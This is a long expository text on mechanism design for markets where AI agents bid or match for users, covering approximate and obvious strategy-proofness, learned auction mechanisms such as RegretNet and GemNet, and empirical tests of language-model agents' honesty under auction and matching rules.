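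Nisan and Ronen call an action feasibly dominant if the agent knows of no situation in which it would rather have done something else. The agent may know replies to only some combinations of the others' actions, and a feasibly dominant action does at least as well as the known reply to each of those combinations. Better actions may exist, as long as the agent cannot find them.

They prove that such an honest action exists under two conditions: the agent must know only about weaknesses in the operator's method, not about other agents' appeals, and the time limit must be long enough for the agent's search for better replies plus a few runs of the method. The agent can then put its whole search into the appeal. The operator will consider the honest allocation and every allocation that the agent's lie could have produced, and will judge them all by the agent's true valuation.

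An agent that searches well raises welfare under this mechanism, but it would undermine a rule that relies on lies being hard to find. The computing time is manageable, since 100 ten-second appeals take about 17 minutes on one processor and less in parallel. Honest bidders could still lose money if nobody submitted a useful appeal, so Nisan and Ronen describe a version in which the operator also tries leaving out each bidder in turn. In the example, this would find the better allocation without P's help.

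The guarantee is weaker than truthfulness. An agent that can guess its rivals' appeals might lie to trigger them, and honesty is usually not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. Nisan and Ronen had not tested whether agents would be honest in practice. The operator also has to run strangers' programs, which read every bid, so it must prevent those programs from sending anything out.

### Tolerating small gains

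A mechanism is approximately truthful, with error ε, if no lie can gain a participant more than ε:

u(v, s) ≥ u(r, s) − ε for every true valuation v, false report r and set of reports s by the others.

If VCG uses a solver that always comes within ε of the best welfare, an agent can gain at most ε by misreporting, whatever the others report. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) uses a common weaker guarantee that limits only the average gain, and only when the others are honest.

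If ε is 1% of the value of an item worth 100, an agent can gain at most 1 by lying. This excludes gains large enough to make every agent search for lies, but 1% of the value can be a large share of profit. An honest agent that buys the item for 98 makes a profit of 2, and a lie might raise that to 3.

Whether an agent looks for a profitable lie depends on how much effort the search takes relative to the gain. Few people would spend ten minutes looking for a way to gain one cent on a one-dollar item. A program that bids 1,000 times a minute could gain up to $10 a minute, or $14,400 a day, from the same lie, so its developer has a good reason to look for it.

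The limit applies to how much an agent gains by lying, not to the size of the lie or the harm to others. Suppose an operator charges nothing for two slots and picks the allocation with the highest reported welfare. One agent values slot 1 at 100 and slot 2 at 99. Another values slot 1 at 50 and slot 2 at nothing. If both are honest, the first gets slot 2 and the second gets slot 1, for a welfare of 149. Neither could gain more than 1 by lying while the other is honest, so the rule meets the weaker standard for these valuations. But if the first agent claims that slot 2 is worthless to it, it gets slot 1 and gains 1, while welfare falls to 100. The second agent could then gain 50 by claiming a value above 100 for slot 1, so the rule fails the stronger standard, which limits each agent's gain whatever the others report.

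An operator also needs to know whether the 1% is a maximum or an average. The average gain can be 1% even if 99 users in 100 gain nothing by lying and the other gains the full value of the item.

Approximate truthfulness works best when each agent trades rarely and the limit on what it can gain by lying holds whatever the other agents do. In a fast, repetitive market, the operator should compare what an agent could gain from a lie over a whole day with the effort of finding that lie once.

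### Making honesty easy to recognise

An agent may lie in a truthful mechanism because it does not see that honesty is best. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that, at any point where an agent could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result it could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best result it could get by departing.

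The sealed second-price auction fails this test and the ascending clock auction passes it, although both sell the item to the same bidder at almost the same price. The table shows the choices of a bidder that values the item at 10.

| Format and choice | Worst gain from honesty | Best gain from departing |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids: bid 10 or bid 12 | 0 | 10, if nobody else bids |
| Clock at 6: stay or leave | 0 | 0 |
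| Clock at 10: leave or stay | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, it has to consider rival bids below 10, between 10 and 12, and above 12 separately to see that bidding 10 beats bidding 12. In an ascending clock auction, it only has to check whether the current price is below its value. Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that an agent can recognise as best without reasoning case by case.

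Shah and Parkes describe obvious strategy-proofness as linking an incentive guarantee to the reasoning needed to recognise it. Deferred acceptance illustrates the gap between the two. It is strategy-proof for applicants but generally not obviously strategy-proof, and all four families of language models that Shah and Parkes tested misreported under it.

Few mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof. Clock auctions are when each bidder wants one particular bundle, but VCG is not in general when bidders have different values for many bundles. The added simplicity over ordinary strategy-proofness helps most when agents are weak or when users want to check what their agents did. It helps little when an agent is strong enough to follow the proof that the mechanism is truthful.

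### Why the revelation principle fails when computing is costly

The revelation principle lets an operator turn any equilibrium of any mechanism into an honest one by doing the agents' strategic calculations for them. This could replace most of these options, but it can also lower welfare. In the team example, a truthful rule has to find the compatible team that the client might have failed to find, so the operator carries out the client's manipulation perfectly, and welfare falls.

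Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), study games in which a player's gain also depends on how much computing its strategy requires. Their simplest example is a player that gains 1 if it does nothing and 0 otherwise. No mechanism can make this player report its private information, because reporting would reduce its gain to 0.

In a richer example, two players each hold a million-digit binary number, and the two numbers are either identical or agree in at most nine places. Each player gains 1 for saying correctly whether the numbers are identical, but only if it has sent no more than ten digits. An intermediary can compare the first ten digits of each number and report whether they match, and it is an equilibrium for both players to use it. A mechanism that required the full numbers would leave the players with no gain, so they would not answer honestly.

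The standard proof ignores such costs. It compares only the outcomes of honesty and lying, while a lie may be cheaper to work out.

### Lying to one's own agent

Delegation brings back a version of the revelation principle. A user describes what it wants, and its agent works out the bids. Dube asks when the user should be honest with the agent, and finds that the most the user can gain by lying is the difference in value to the user between the best action that any report would make the agent take and the action that follows an honest report.

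Suppose an agent bids whatever value its user reports. The user should report honestly in a second-price auction, where bidding the true value is best. An honest report gains the user nothing in a first-price auction, because a winning agent pays the user's full value. If that value is 10 and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the user should report 5. The agent then wins half the time, and the user gains 2.50 on average.

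The result is the opposite for agents that learn from experience. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied two agents that used low-regret methods such as Hedge to bid repeatedly for the same kind of item.

Suppose two agents bid for their users in a second-price auction, and one user reports a value of 1 and the other 0.5. The first agent soon learns that bids above 0.5 always win. The second agent then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it stops learning which bids are better. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, and in the simulation the winner paid about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if the second agent had bid its user's reported value.

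A user with a true value of 0.4 can gain by overstating it. If the user reports 0.4 against a rival who reports 0.5, the user almost always loses. If the user reports 1, the user almost always wins, pays about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the user who values it less, and a fifth of the welfare is lost. Bidding the true value is still a best choice in any single round, but overstating it is profitable because it changes what the rival's agent learns and therefore how that agent bids later. The rival can respond by reporting a higher value, which raises the average price. Once the rival's report approaches 0.8, overstating is no longer profitable.

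When two learning agents compete in a first-price auction, the winning agent saves money by lowering its bid. If it bids too low, the other agent starts to win and learns to bid close to its own value. The winner ends up paying about the second-highest value, as in a second-price auction with honest bidders, so users gain almost nothing by lying to their agents about what the item is worth to them.

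Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result under narrow conditions:

- There are two bidders with fixed values, and the same kind of item is for sale every time.
- Bids come in small fixed steps, and agents never bid above the reported value.
- Each agent rarely uses a bid that has so far earned clearly less than another.
- The long-run distribution of bids settles down. Simulations suggest that it does for methods like Hedge, but this is not proved.

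The second-price theorem likewise covers two bidders with fixed values, and Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller effects when many advertisers with varying values compete. The first-price result does not extend to auctions of several advertising slots. In their example, two users value a click at 1, and the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value allowed to its agent and the other reports about 0.54. The seller receives 11% of the welfare, compared with 31% when both users report their true values.

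An operator can fix the second-price auction by making sure that losing agents keep learning. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) analyses randomized truthful auctions in which each agent learns to bid the value its user reported, whatever the others report, so users do best by reporting honestly. For instance, the operator could occasionally pick a random bidder and a random price, and sell the item to that bidder at that price if its bid is higher. An agent would then miss worthwhile purchases if it bid too low and risk paying more than the reported value if it bid too high. These random rounds reduce welfare somewhat because the item may not go to the bidder who values it most.

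The same problem arises outside auctions. In Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, two firms let learning agents decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each earns 1/36. If only one firm lies, it can raise its profit to 1/32 by reporting a cost of 3/8, which makes its agent produce more and the rival's agent produce less. If both lie, they report 2/5 in equilibrium and earn 1/50 each. Compared with truthful reporting, the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5, which benefits buyers, and total welfare rises by 8%.

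Users can also affect the outcome by choosing a different agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz give a stylised example in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. Two parties to a contract each choose a strong or a cheap model, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices, which improves its bargaining position. In equilibrium, both choose the cheap model and the second party uses the tool, for a gain of 3.90 each. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, gaining 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, the parties still choose cheap models, but their total gain rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party's gain falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would oppose the ban unless the first party compensated it.

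## Designing rules by computer

People devised all the rules described so far and proved theorems about them. If none of these rules fits a market builder's setting, the builder can describe the setting to a computer and have it search for a suitable mechanism, which is called automated mechanism design. The resulting mechanism is specific to that market, so the builder has to repeat the search when the market changes.

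### A mechanism as an optimisation problem

*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proposed this approach. The designer lists the participants, the possible outcomes and the valuations each participant might have, with the probability of each combination of valuations. The designer also picks an objective, such as welfare or revenue. Because of the revelation principle, the computer need only search truthful mechanisms.

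The unknowns are the rules themselves. When the participants report the valuations v, the mechanism picks outcome o with probability x(v, o) and charges participant i the amount pᵢ(v). If P(v) is the probability of v, a designer who wants revenue maximises

sum over v of P(v) · (sum over i of pᵢ(v)).

Let v₋ᵢ be the other participants' valuations. If participant i has the true valuation vᵢ and reports r, its average gain is

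uᵢ(r, v₋ᵢ) = (sum over o of vᵢ(o) · x(r, v₋ᵢ, o)) − pᵢ(r, v₋ᵢ).

The rules must satisfy two conditions for every participant i, every combination of valuations and every false report r:

- participation: uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ 0
- truthfulness: uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(r, v₋ᵢ)

The probabilities x(v, o) must also be at least 0 and add up to 1 for each v. Conitzer and Sandholm's original program had no payments and no participation condition. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) includes both.

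Suppose a single buyer values an item at 1 or 3, with equal probability. Let x₁ and x₃ be the probabilities that the buyer gets the item after reporting 1 or 3, and let p₁ and p₃ be the payments. The designer maximises (p₁ + p₃)/2. A buyer with value 1 must be willing to take part, so p₁ ≤ x₁. A buyer with value 3 must not gain by reporting 1, so 3x₃ − p₃ ≥ 3x₁ − p₁. Together, these conditions limit p₃ to 3x₃ − 2x₁ and revenue to

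(3x₃ − x₁)/2.

Expected revenue is highest when x₃ is 1 and x₁ is 0, so the best mechanism is a posted price of 3, which earns 1.5 on average. Selling to the buyer with value 1 as well would bring in 1 from that buyer, but the operator would have to lower the price for the buyer with value 3 from 3 to 1. A designer who wanted to maximize welfare would always sell the item, at a price of at most 1, which would raise average welfare from 1.5 to 2.

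### Lotteries and the size of the program

The objective and all the conditions are sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so the problem is a linear program. A computer can solve it in polynomial time for any fixed number of participants. The solution may be a lottery. If the designer rules out lotteries, each x(v, o) must be 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, even with two participants, no payments and welfare as the objective.

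Lotteries can also increase welfare. Suppose a participant is equally likely to be mild or keen. If mild, it values outcomes A, B and C at 1, 2 and 0, and if keen, at 8, 2 and 0. A second participant values only C, at 4. Total welfare is highest with A when the first participant is keen and with C when it is mild, but under that rule a mild participant would claim to be keen to get A. Without lotteries, the best truthful rule therefore picks A for a keen participant and B for a mild one, for an average welfare of (8 + 2)/2 = 5. Replacing B with an even lottery between B and C gives a mild participant 1 on average, as much as it could get by lying, and raises average welfare to 5.5.

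Payments can make the problem easy even without lotteries. If someone outside the group, such as a seller, may keep the money, VCG maximises welfare. Conitzer lists the case where the participants' payments must add up to zero as an open problem.

The linear program grows very quickly. Ten participants with ten possible valuations each have 10^10 combinations of valuations. With 100 outcomes, the program needs a trillion variables for the outcomes alone, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. It also needs the 900 billion truthfulness conditions counted earlier. Bayesian truthfulness requires only 900 such conditions but the same trillion variables.

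Even much smaller markets are difficult. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) tried the program on two bidders and three items, rounding each item's value to one of five levels. The program had about 100,000 variables and 4 million conditions, and a commercial solver took 69 hours to solve it. Because the rounding was coarse, some bidders paid more than their items were worth to them.

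### Training a network to discourage lies

Dütting and colleagues replaced the table of unknowns with two neural networks, together called RegretNet. The allocation network takes all the bids and outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item. Its last step scales these probabilities so they add up to at most 1 for each item. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and the bidder pays that fraction of the value it reported for what it receives. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than its items are worth.

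The design does not guarantee truthfulness, so the training has to encourage it. A bidder's regret here is the most it could gain by misreporting. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws 128 sets of valuations from the distribution.
2. For each bidder in each set, it starts from some false report and adjusts it 25 times, each time in the direction that most increases the bidder's gain.
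3. It uses the gains from these lies to estimate each bidder's average regret, Rᵢ.
4. It adjusts the networks to reduce −revenue + (sum of λᵢRᵢ) + (ρ/2)(sum of Rᵢ)².
5. Every 100 rounds, it raises each penalty λᵢ by ρ times the remaining regret, so the penalty keeps growing as long as lies pay.

For the buyer with value 1 or 3, a rule that charges whatever the buyer reports would earn 2 on average if the buyer is honest. But a buyer with value 3 could gain 2 by reporting 1, so average regret is 1. Without the squared term, this rule scores 2 − λ and the posted price of 3 scores 1.5, so the posted price is better once λ exceeds 0.5. With a lower penalty, training would favour a rule whose revenue depends on buyers not noticing that they can lie. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes that the designer's initial settings for λ and ρ control this trade-off between revenue and regret.

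In early tests with one buyer and two items, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.554, slightly more than the known optimum of 0.550. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small remaining regret, which was below 0.001. For two bidders and two items, where the optimum was unknown, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier computer-designed auction. RegretNet took about nine hours on the problem that had taken the linear program 69 hours, and less than 13 hours on a problem with five bidders and ten items.

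### Networks that are truthful by construction

Other designs allow only truthful rules. The simplest, RochetNet, learns a menu of bundles and prices for a single buyer and gives the buyer the option that is best according to its report. The menu is the same whatever the buyer reports, so lying cannot get it a better option. RochetNet does not work for several bidders who compete for the same items.

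*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) describes affine maximisers as VCG with adjustable settings. The mechanism multiplies each bidder's reported values by a weight, adds a bonus to some allocations and picks the allocation with the highest total. Payments follow the VCG formula, corrected for the weights. In the example with one buyer, a bonus of 3 for not selling results in a price of 3. A network can learn the weights and bonuses, and the mechanism will remain truthful. However, many truthful rules do not have this form, and the best one may be among them.

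*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) extends menus to several bidders. Each bidder's menu depends only on the other bidders' reports, and two bidders may choose the same item from their separate menus. Training penalises such clashes but does not remove them all, so a second program then adjusts the prices until the bidders' choices no longer clash. This is always possible, because the program can raise prices until a bidder prefers to buy nothing. The program checks only a grid of valuations, but it leaves a safety margin based on how fast the network's outputs can change between grid points. The resulting rule is exactly truthful for all valuations in the range the designer chose.

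With two bidders, two items and a grid of 100 by 100 points, the simplest version of the price adjustment would take about three years, because it would solve 10,000 integer programs at almost three hours each. Wang and colleagues reduced this to about an hour, mainly by keeping most of the choices that the network had already got right and ignoring menu options that cost a bidder more than they were worth to it. The number of programs still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

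The table shows average revenue in their tests, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second row uses the auction that Roger Myerson proved in 1981 to be best for a single item and independent values. It converts each value v into a virtual value,

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability of a value below v and f is the probability density. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins, unless it is negative. Here the virtual value is 2v − 1, so the rule is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5.

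| Design | Revenue, 2 bidders and 2 items | Revenue, 3 bidders and 5 items | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.667 | 2.500 | Revenue, because it ignores the distribution |
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | 2.657 | Any gain from selling items together |
| Learned affine maximiser | 0.863 | 2.801 | Truthful rules of other forms |
| GemNet | 0.878 | 3.124 | Computing time after training |
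| RegretNet or a later variant | 0.908 | 2.651 | Exact truthfulness |

The last row's revenue assumes honest bids, but the researchers found that bidders could gain by lying, by an average of 0.0005 in the smaller market and 0.011 in the larger one. GemNet covers bidders who want only one item or whose values for items add up. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) handles bidders with separate values for bundles, but its mechanisms are only approximately truthful.

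### Proving that a trained rule is truthful

A search for profitable lies can show that a mechanism is not truthful, but it cannot prove that a mechanism is truthful. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that the regret found by a search is only a lower bound, because the search may miss the most profitable lie.

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, prove a result for single-item auctions in which bidders' values are correlated. Even approximating the best deterministic auction in this setting is NP-hard with three or more bidders. A natural extension of Myerson's rule gives the item to the bidder who adds the most expected revenue, but it is rarely monotone, so a bidder may lose the item by bidding more. Guo and colleagues train a neural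 network to imitate this rule, keeping it too small to copy the fine details, which removes most of the monotonicity violations.

Guo and colleagues then check the network for every possible bid. Each node outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. With a yes-or-no variable for each node to record which case applies, the whole network becomes a set of linear conditions. An integer program can then search all combinations of bids for a bidder who wins with one bid but loses with a higher one. If it finds none, the rule is monotone, and charging each winner its critical price makes the rule truthful. If it finds one, they can add that case to the training data and train again. As a last resort, they raise the winner's price to the point above which that bidder always wins, and sell nothing if the bid is lower.

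Guo and colleagues measure revenue against an upper bound that truthful auctions may be unable to reach. With two bidders, their networks fell short of it by 0.26% on average, compared with 2.7% for a version of RegretNet that had passed the same check and 4.2% for a second-price auction with the best minimum price. With five bidders, the shortfalls were 0.87%, 2.8% and 2.4%, so the verified RegretNet earned less than the simpler second-price auction. They did little to tune RegretNet, and their own method needs the exact distribution of values, while RegretNet needs only samples. They conclude that violations of truthfulness inflated the original RegretNet's revenue figures.

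Exact checks work only for small networks. Guo and colleagues use networks with two layers of 20 nodes. With layers of 50 nodes and five bidders, checking one auction took 21 to 100 minutes. The method also requires that truthfulness reduce to monotonicity, as it does for a single item, and for identical units if each bidder wants only one. There is no equally simple test for bidders who want several different items, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the theory of verifying learned mechanisms as still emerging.

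When a network is too large to verify, an auditor can still look for the source of bad incentives. Kong and colleagues examined a trained auction for two bidders and five items by breaking its internal signals down into 512 features. Strengthening or weakening a feature while the auction ran changed the outcome, and 165 features steadily moved a quantity such as revenue or a bidder's gain in the expected direction. Strengthening 26 of these significantly increased the gains from lying, while strengthening 17 others reduced them. Doubling the most harmful feature raised the regret found by the search by 0.033. An operator could use these results to decide where to test hardest, but the audit does not certify anything, because it also measures regret by search.

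### How much data a learned rule needs

A designer who has only samples of valuations may pick the wrong rule. In the example with one buyer, a price of 3 earns more than a price of 1 if more than a third of buyers have the higher value, and in fact half do. But about 17% of the time, a designer who looks at ten past buyers will see three or fewer with the higher value, set the price at 1 and lose a third of the revenue. With 100 past buyers, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

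The number of samples needed to make such errors unlikely is called the sample complexity, and it is higher for more flexible rules. Dütting and colleagues proved that the difference between RegretNet's average regret on its training data and on new data is at most of the order of

√(R · d · log(L · W · K)/L),

plus a smaller term. Here L is the number of sampled sets of valuations, R the number of layers, d the number of weights, W a limit on their total size and K the number of nodes per layer. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

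The bound is too loose to use in practice. A RegretNet for one buyer and two items, with two layers of 100 nodes in each network, has about 21,000 weights. Even with the 640,000 samples that Dütting and colleagues used, the bound exceeds 1, although no bidder in their theorem can gain more than 1. Their test on 10,000 new samples, where regret stayed very low, is better evidence. They also report that about 5,000 training samples worked well in small markets.

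An exchange that holds 1,000 auctions a day needs five days to collect 5,000 samples and almost two years to collect 640,000. These samples must be valuations, and past bids are valuations only if bidders bid honestly under the old rule. If the old rule was a first-price auction, the operator would first have to estimate how far below their valuations bidders had bid.

### When the population of agents changes

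A rule can also fail because the market changes after training. If the share of buyers with value 3 falls from a half to a quarter, a price of 3 earns only 0.75 on average, while a price of 1 would earn 1. The posted price remains truthful because its truthfulness does not depend on the distribution. The same is true of menus, affine maximisers and verified networks, as long as valuations stay within the range the designer allowed for. RegretNet lacks this protection because its regret is an average over the training distribution, and lies that were seldom profitable before may often be profitable in the new population.

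Correlation between users' values is easy to overlook because each user's values may look the same with or without it. Guo and colleagues tested seven distributions in which two bidders' values were correlated, though each bidder's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Myerson's auction, designed as if the values were independent, earned 1% to 7% less than the group's networks. Correlation could increase in a market of AI agents if many users switch to the same model, since its errors in estimating values would then affect all of them.

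### Language models that write mechanisms

People can read and check a few lines of code more easily than they can interpret a neural network. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, have a language model write the central part of a mechanism as a short Python function. A fixed program repairs the function so that the mechanism is truthful, then scores it on thousands of simulated bids. The model then writes a new function based on some of the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a similar process to choose sites for several facilities, and has the model describe each mechanism in a few sentences as well as in code.

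Liu and colleagues first tested whether a model could rediscover Myerson's virtual value. GPT-3.5-Turbo started from a function that always returned 0 and reached the formula after about 200 attempts. Stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote it within one or two attempts and explained that it came from Myerson. They were recalling a known answer, which would not help with an unsolved problem. When the researchers removed the prompt's opening sentence, which told the model that it was a mechanism design expert, GPT-4o no longer connected the task to Myerson's work and searched step by step.

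A harder test was to redistribute VCG payments in a group with no seller to receive them. The aim is to return as much of the money as possible to the participants without ever paying out more than came in. To keep bidding truthful, each participant's refund may depend only on the others' bids. With four bidders, two identical units and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, VCG collects 0.8 on average.

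| Refund rule | Average amount returned | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier rule by hand: half the lowest bid among the others | 0.4935 | 62% |
| Code by a language model | 0.5838 | 73% |
| Code by a language model imitating a trained network | 0.5917 | 74% |
| The trained network itself | 0.6254 | 78% |

The model's code clearly improved on the rule that people had found, but the network did even better. In an auction for two bidders with correlated values, the model's code earned 0.3857, the same as Myerson's auction, while RegretNet earned 0.3878. Most of these experiments used DeepSeek-V3, which is now well behind the best models, so a builder could reasonably expect better results from a new attempt with a stronger model.

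The repair program matters as much as the language model because truthfulness depends on it. In the auction, it lowers the winner's bid from the maximum in steps of 0.00001 until the winner would lose, then charges roughly the bid at that point. The repair can miss an irregularity in the function that is narrower than one step. The code is short enough that a person or a proof checker may be able to rule that out.

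### Checks before deployment

A builder should first compare the learned rule with a simple truthful one, such as a second-price auction with a minimum price, on valuations not used in training. If the learned rule earns only slightly more, the simple one is the better choice, because users can understand it and it depends less on the data.

If the learned rule has no proof of truthfulness, the builder should search for profitable lies much harder than the training program did. Dütting and colleagues used 25 search steps per lie in training, but 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points in testing. The builder should check the largest gain from lying as well as the average, since a user's agent needs to find only one profitable lie. If there is a proof, the builder should check that it covers the software that will run, including its handling of payments, rounding, ties and bids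 outside the expected range.

The builder should also rerun the comparison on altered populations, for example with fewer high-value users or with correlated values, and decide in advance how large a drop in revenue or welfare would justify retraining.

Retraining can give users a reason to lie. A buyer with value 3 who faces a price of 3 loses nothing by refusing to buy. If the operator then retrains on recent sales and lowers the price to 1, the buyer gains 2 on every later purchase. The operator can remove this incentive by setting each user's prices from only other users' data. Even then, the forecasts of revenue and welfare may be wrong, because they assume that agents are honest whenever honesty is their best strategy, and language models sometimes are not.

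## Testing a mechanism on language-model agents

A language-model agent may not report honestly even under a truthful mechanism. It learns the rules from a written description, and it may misread them or bid as it would in another kind of auction. Before opening a market, an operator should therefore test the mechanism with the models that will use it, on cases where the operator knows the right answer.

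### A test procedure

1. The operator gives each agent a valuation or a ranking, so it knows the truth that only users know in a real market.
2. It computes the ideal outcome, by trying every allocation if the market is small.
3. It runs the agents many times with fresh valuations and records every message.
4. It measures how close the outcomes came to the ideal, how often agents told the truth and, in matching markets, how often the outcome was stable, meaning that no two participants preferred each other to their partners.
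5. It searches for the lie that would have gained each agent the most, by holding the other reports fixed and rerunning the mechanism with different reports from that agent.

The last step takes little computation in a small market. Five options have 120 rankings, so testing every alternative ranking for five agents in 100 trials takes 59,500 runs of a fast procedure. If the tests show that a lie would have gained an agent a lot, the rule needs to change. If agents lied even though no lie would have helped them, the operator should look at the wording or the model.

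A test that measures only efficiency can miss dishonest bidding. In Albayaydh and Zhao's second-price auction test, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, although Llama 4 Scout bid honestly in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in only one. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and Llama 3.1 8B's bids for the top bidder ranged from 75 to 100, which was always enough to win. If the nearest rival had valued the item at 85 and bid that amount, a bid of 75 would have lost. Tests should therefore include cases where the top two valuations are close.

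The operator should repeat the test with different models, wordings, numbers of agents and amounts of feedback. The number of agents matters because a larger market is more likely to include at least one dishonest agent. If each agent is independently honest 95% of the time, all agents are honest in 77% of markets with five agents but in only 8% of markets with 50.

### Free negotiation against five matching rules

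*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, by Yukihiro Hoshino and colleagues, is the largest test of this kind for matching. Five agents on one side, such as job seekers, had to pair up with five on the other, such as companies. The researchers compared two forms of free negotiation and five central mechanisms, using three stories (jobs, high schools and nurseries), five sets of preferences and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran 100 trials of each of the 210 combinations. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier for an agent to find a lie that benefits it.

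Both forms of negotiation ran for up to 30 rounds. In each round, an applicant and a company sent each other one message, and they could agree to match at any time. A computer paired applicants with companies at random each round in the passive form, while applicants chose whom to contact in the active form.

Under the central mechanisms, each applicant submitted one ranking:

- **Deferred acceptance (DA):** companies hold their best applicant only provisionally while rejected applicants keep applying.
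- **The Boston mechanism:** this works like DA, but each acceptance is final at once. An applicant rejected by its first choice may find its second already full.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA):** this first runs DA. It then looks for applicants who held a place for a while, kept someone else out and lost the place later. It deletes that place from their lists and runs DA again.
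- **Random serial dictatorship (RSD):** applicants take turns in random order, and each gets its favourite among the remaining companies.
- **Top trading cycles (TTC):** each applicant points to its favourite company, and each company points to the applicant it ranks highest. Following the pointers always leads to a loop. Applicants in the loop get the companies they point to and leave, and the rest repeat the process.

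The table gives the results across settings. An outcome counts as efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse.

| Market | Strategy-proof for applicants | Stable outcomes | Efficient outcomes | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive negotiation | – | At most 60% | At most 46% | – |
| Active negotiation | – | Mostly below 70% | Mostly below 70% | – |
| DA | Yes | At least 86% | High, except where honest rankings lead to an inefficient outcome | Close to 100% in most settings |
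| EADA | No | Usually below DA | Mostly 60–100% | Usually below DA |
| Boston | No | Usually below DA | Below EADA and TTC | By far the lowest |
| RSD | Yes | Usually below DA | At least 99% | 99–100% |
| TTC | Yes | Usually below DA | Mostly 80–100%, but under 50% in some job markets | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, usually below EADA; with GPT-5.2, usually above EADA |

Active negotiation reached stable outcomes in 99% or 100% of trials in three settings. With GPT-5.2 and one set of preferences, it was efficient in 84% to 93% of trials, in some cases more often than TTC or EADA. But to rely on this method, an operator would have to know in advance that its market was one where negotiation works well. GPT-5.2 also ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so the trials did not test its full ability to negotiate.

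Gemini's behaviour under TTC is surprising because lying can't help there. Suppose an applicant has top priority at company Y but prefers X. Y keeps pointing to the applicant until the applicant leaves, so the applicant can safely rank X first. An agent might still rank Y first to avoid losing it, but it would then get Y immediately and give up any chance of X. An agent has to follow the pointers through several rounds to see that this caution is pointless.

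Agents can gain by lying under EADA, but only in some markets, and the useful lies are hard to find. Agents that lied under EADA often ended up worse off, whereas those that lied under Boston often got a company they liked more. Agents can therefore be more honest under a rule that is not strategy-proof than under one that is, if the profitable lies are hard to find and the strategy-proof rule is hard to understand. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents misunderstood the rules or reasoned too much about strategy.

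People show a similar pattern with a different pair of rules. In an earlier experiment with two of the same sets of preferences, about 55% of people were honest under DA and 70% under EADA. The agents were more honest under both rules, at 95% and 87% of the time, and followed the order the theory predicts. The paper's appendix gives the same instructions for DA and EADA, and they describe EADA. This is probably a printing error, because agents with identical instructions would not have differed so consistently, but anyone repeating the study should check it.

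The story also affected the outcomes, although the underlying problem was the same in all three. Averaged over all seven markets, 60% of outcomes were efficient in the job story and 67% in each of the other two. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.2, which lied more often when the applicants were job seekers.

### Sealed bids and clocks

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes tested four older models in auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. The second-price auction used either sealed bids or an ascending clock, and the clock format is obviously strategy-proof. The table shows the average bid minus the bidder's value.

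| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

These averages understate the errors, because bids above and below value cancel out. Claude's sealed bids missed its value by about $2 on average, four times what the table suggests. A test should report the average size of the errors as well.

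Many of the errors came from bidding below value, which suits first-price auctions because it leaves room for profit. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is 0.67 times the bidder's value if the winner pays the highest bid, equal to the value if the winner pays the second-highest, and twice the value if the winner pays the third-highest. GPT-4o bid 0.82, 0.88 and 0.88 times its value in the three formats, so its bids hardly changed with the payment rule.

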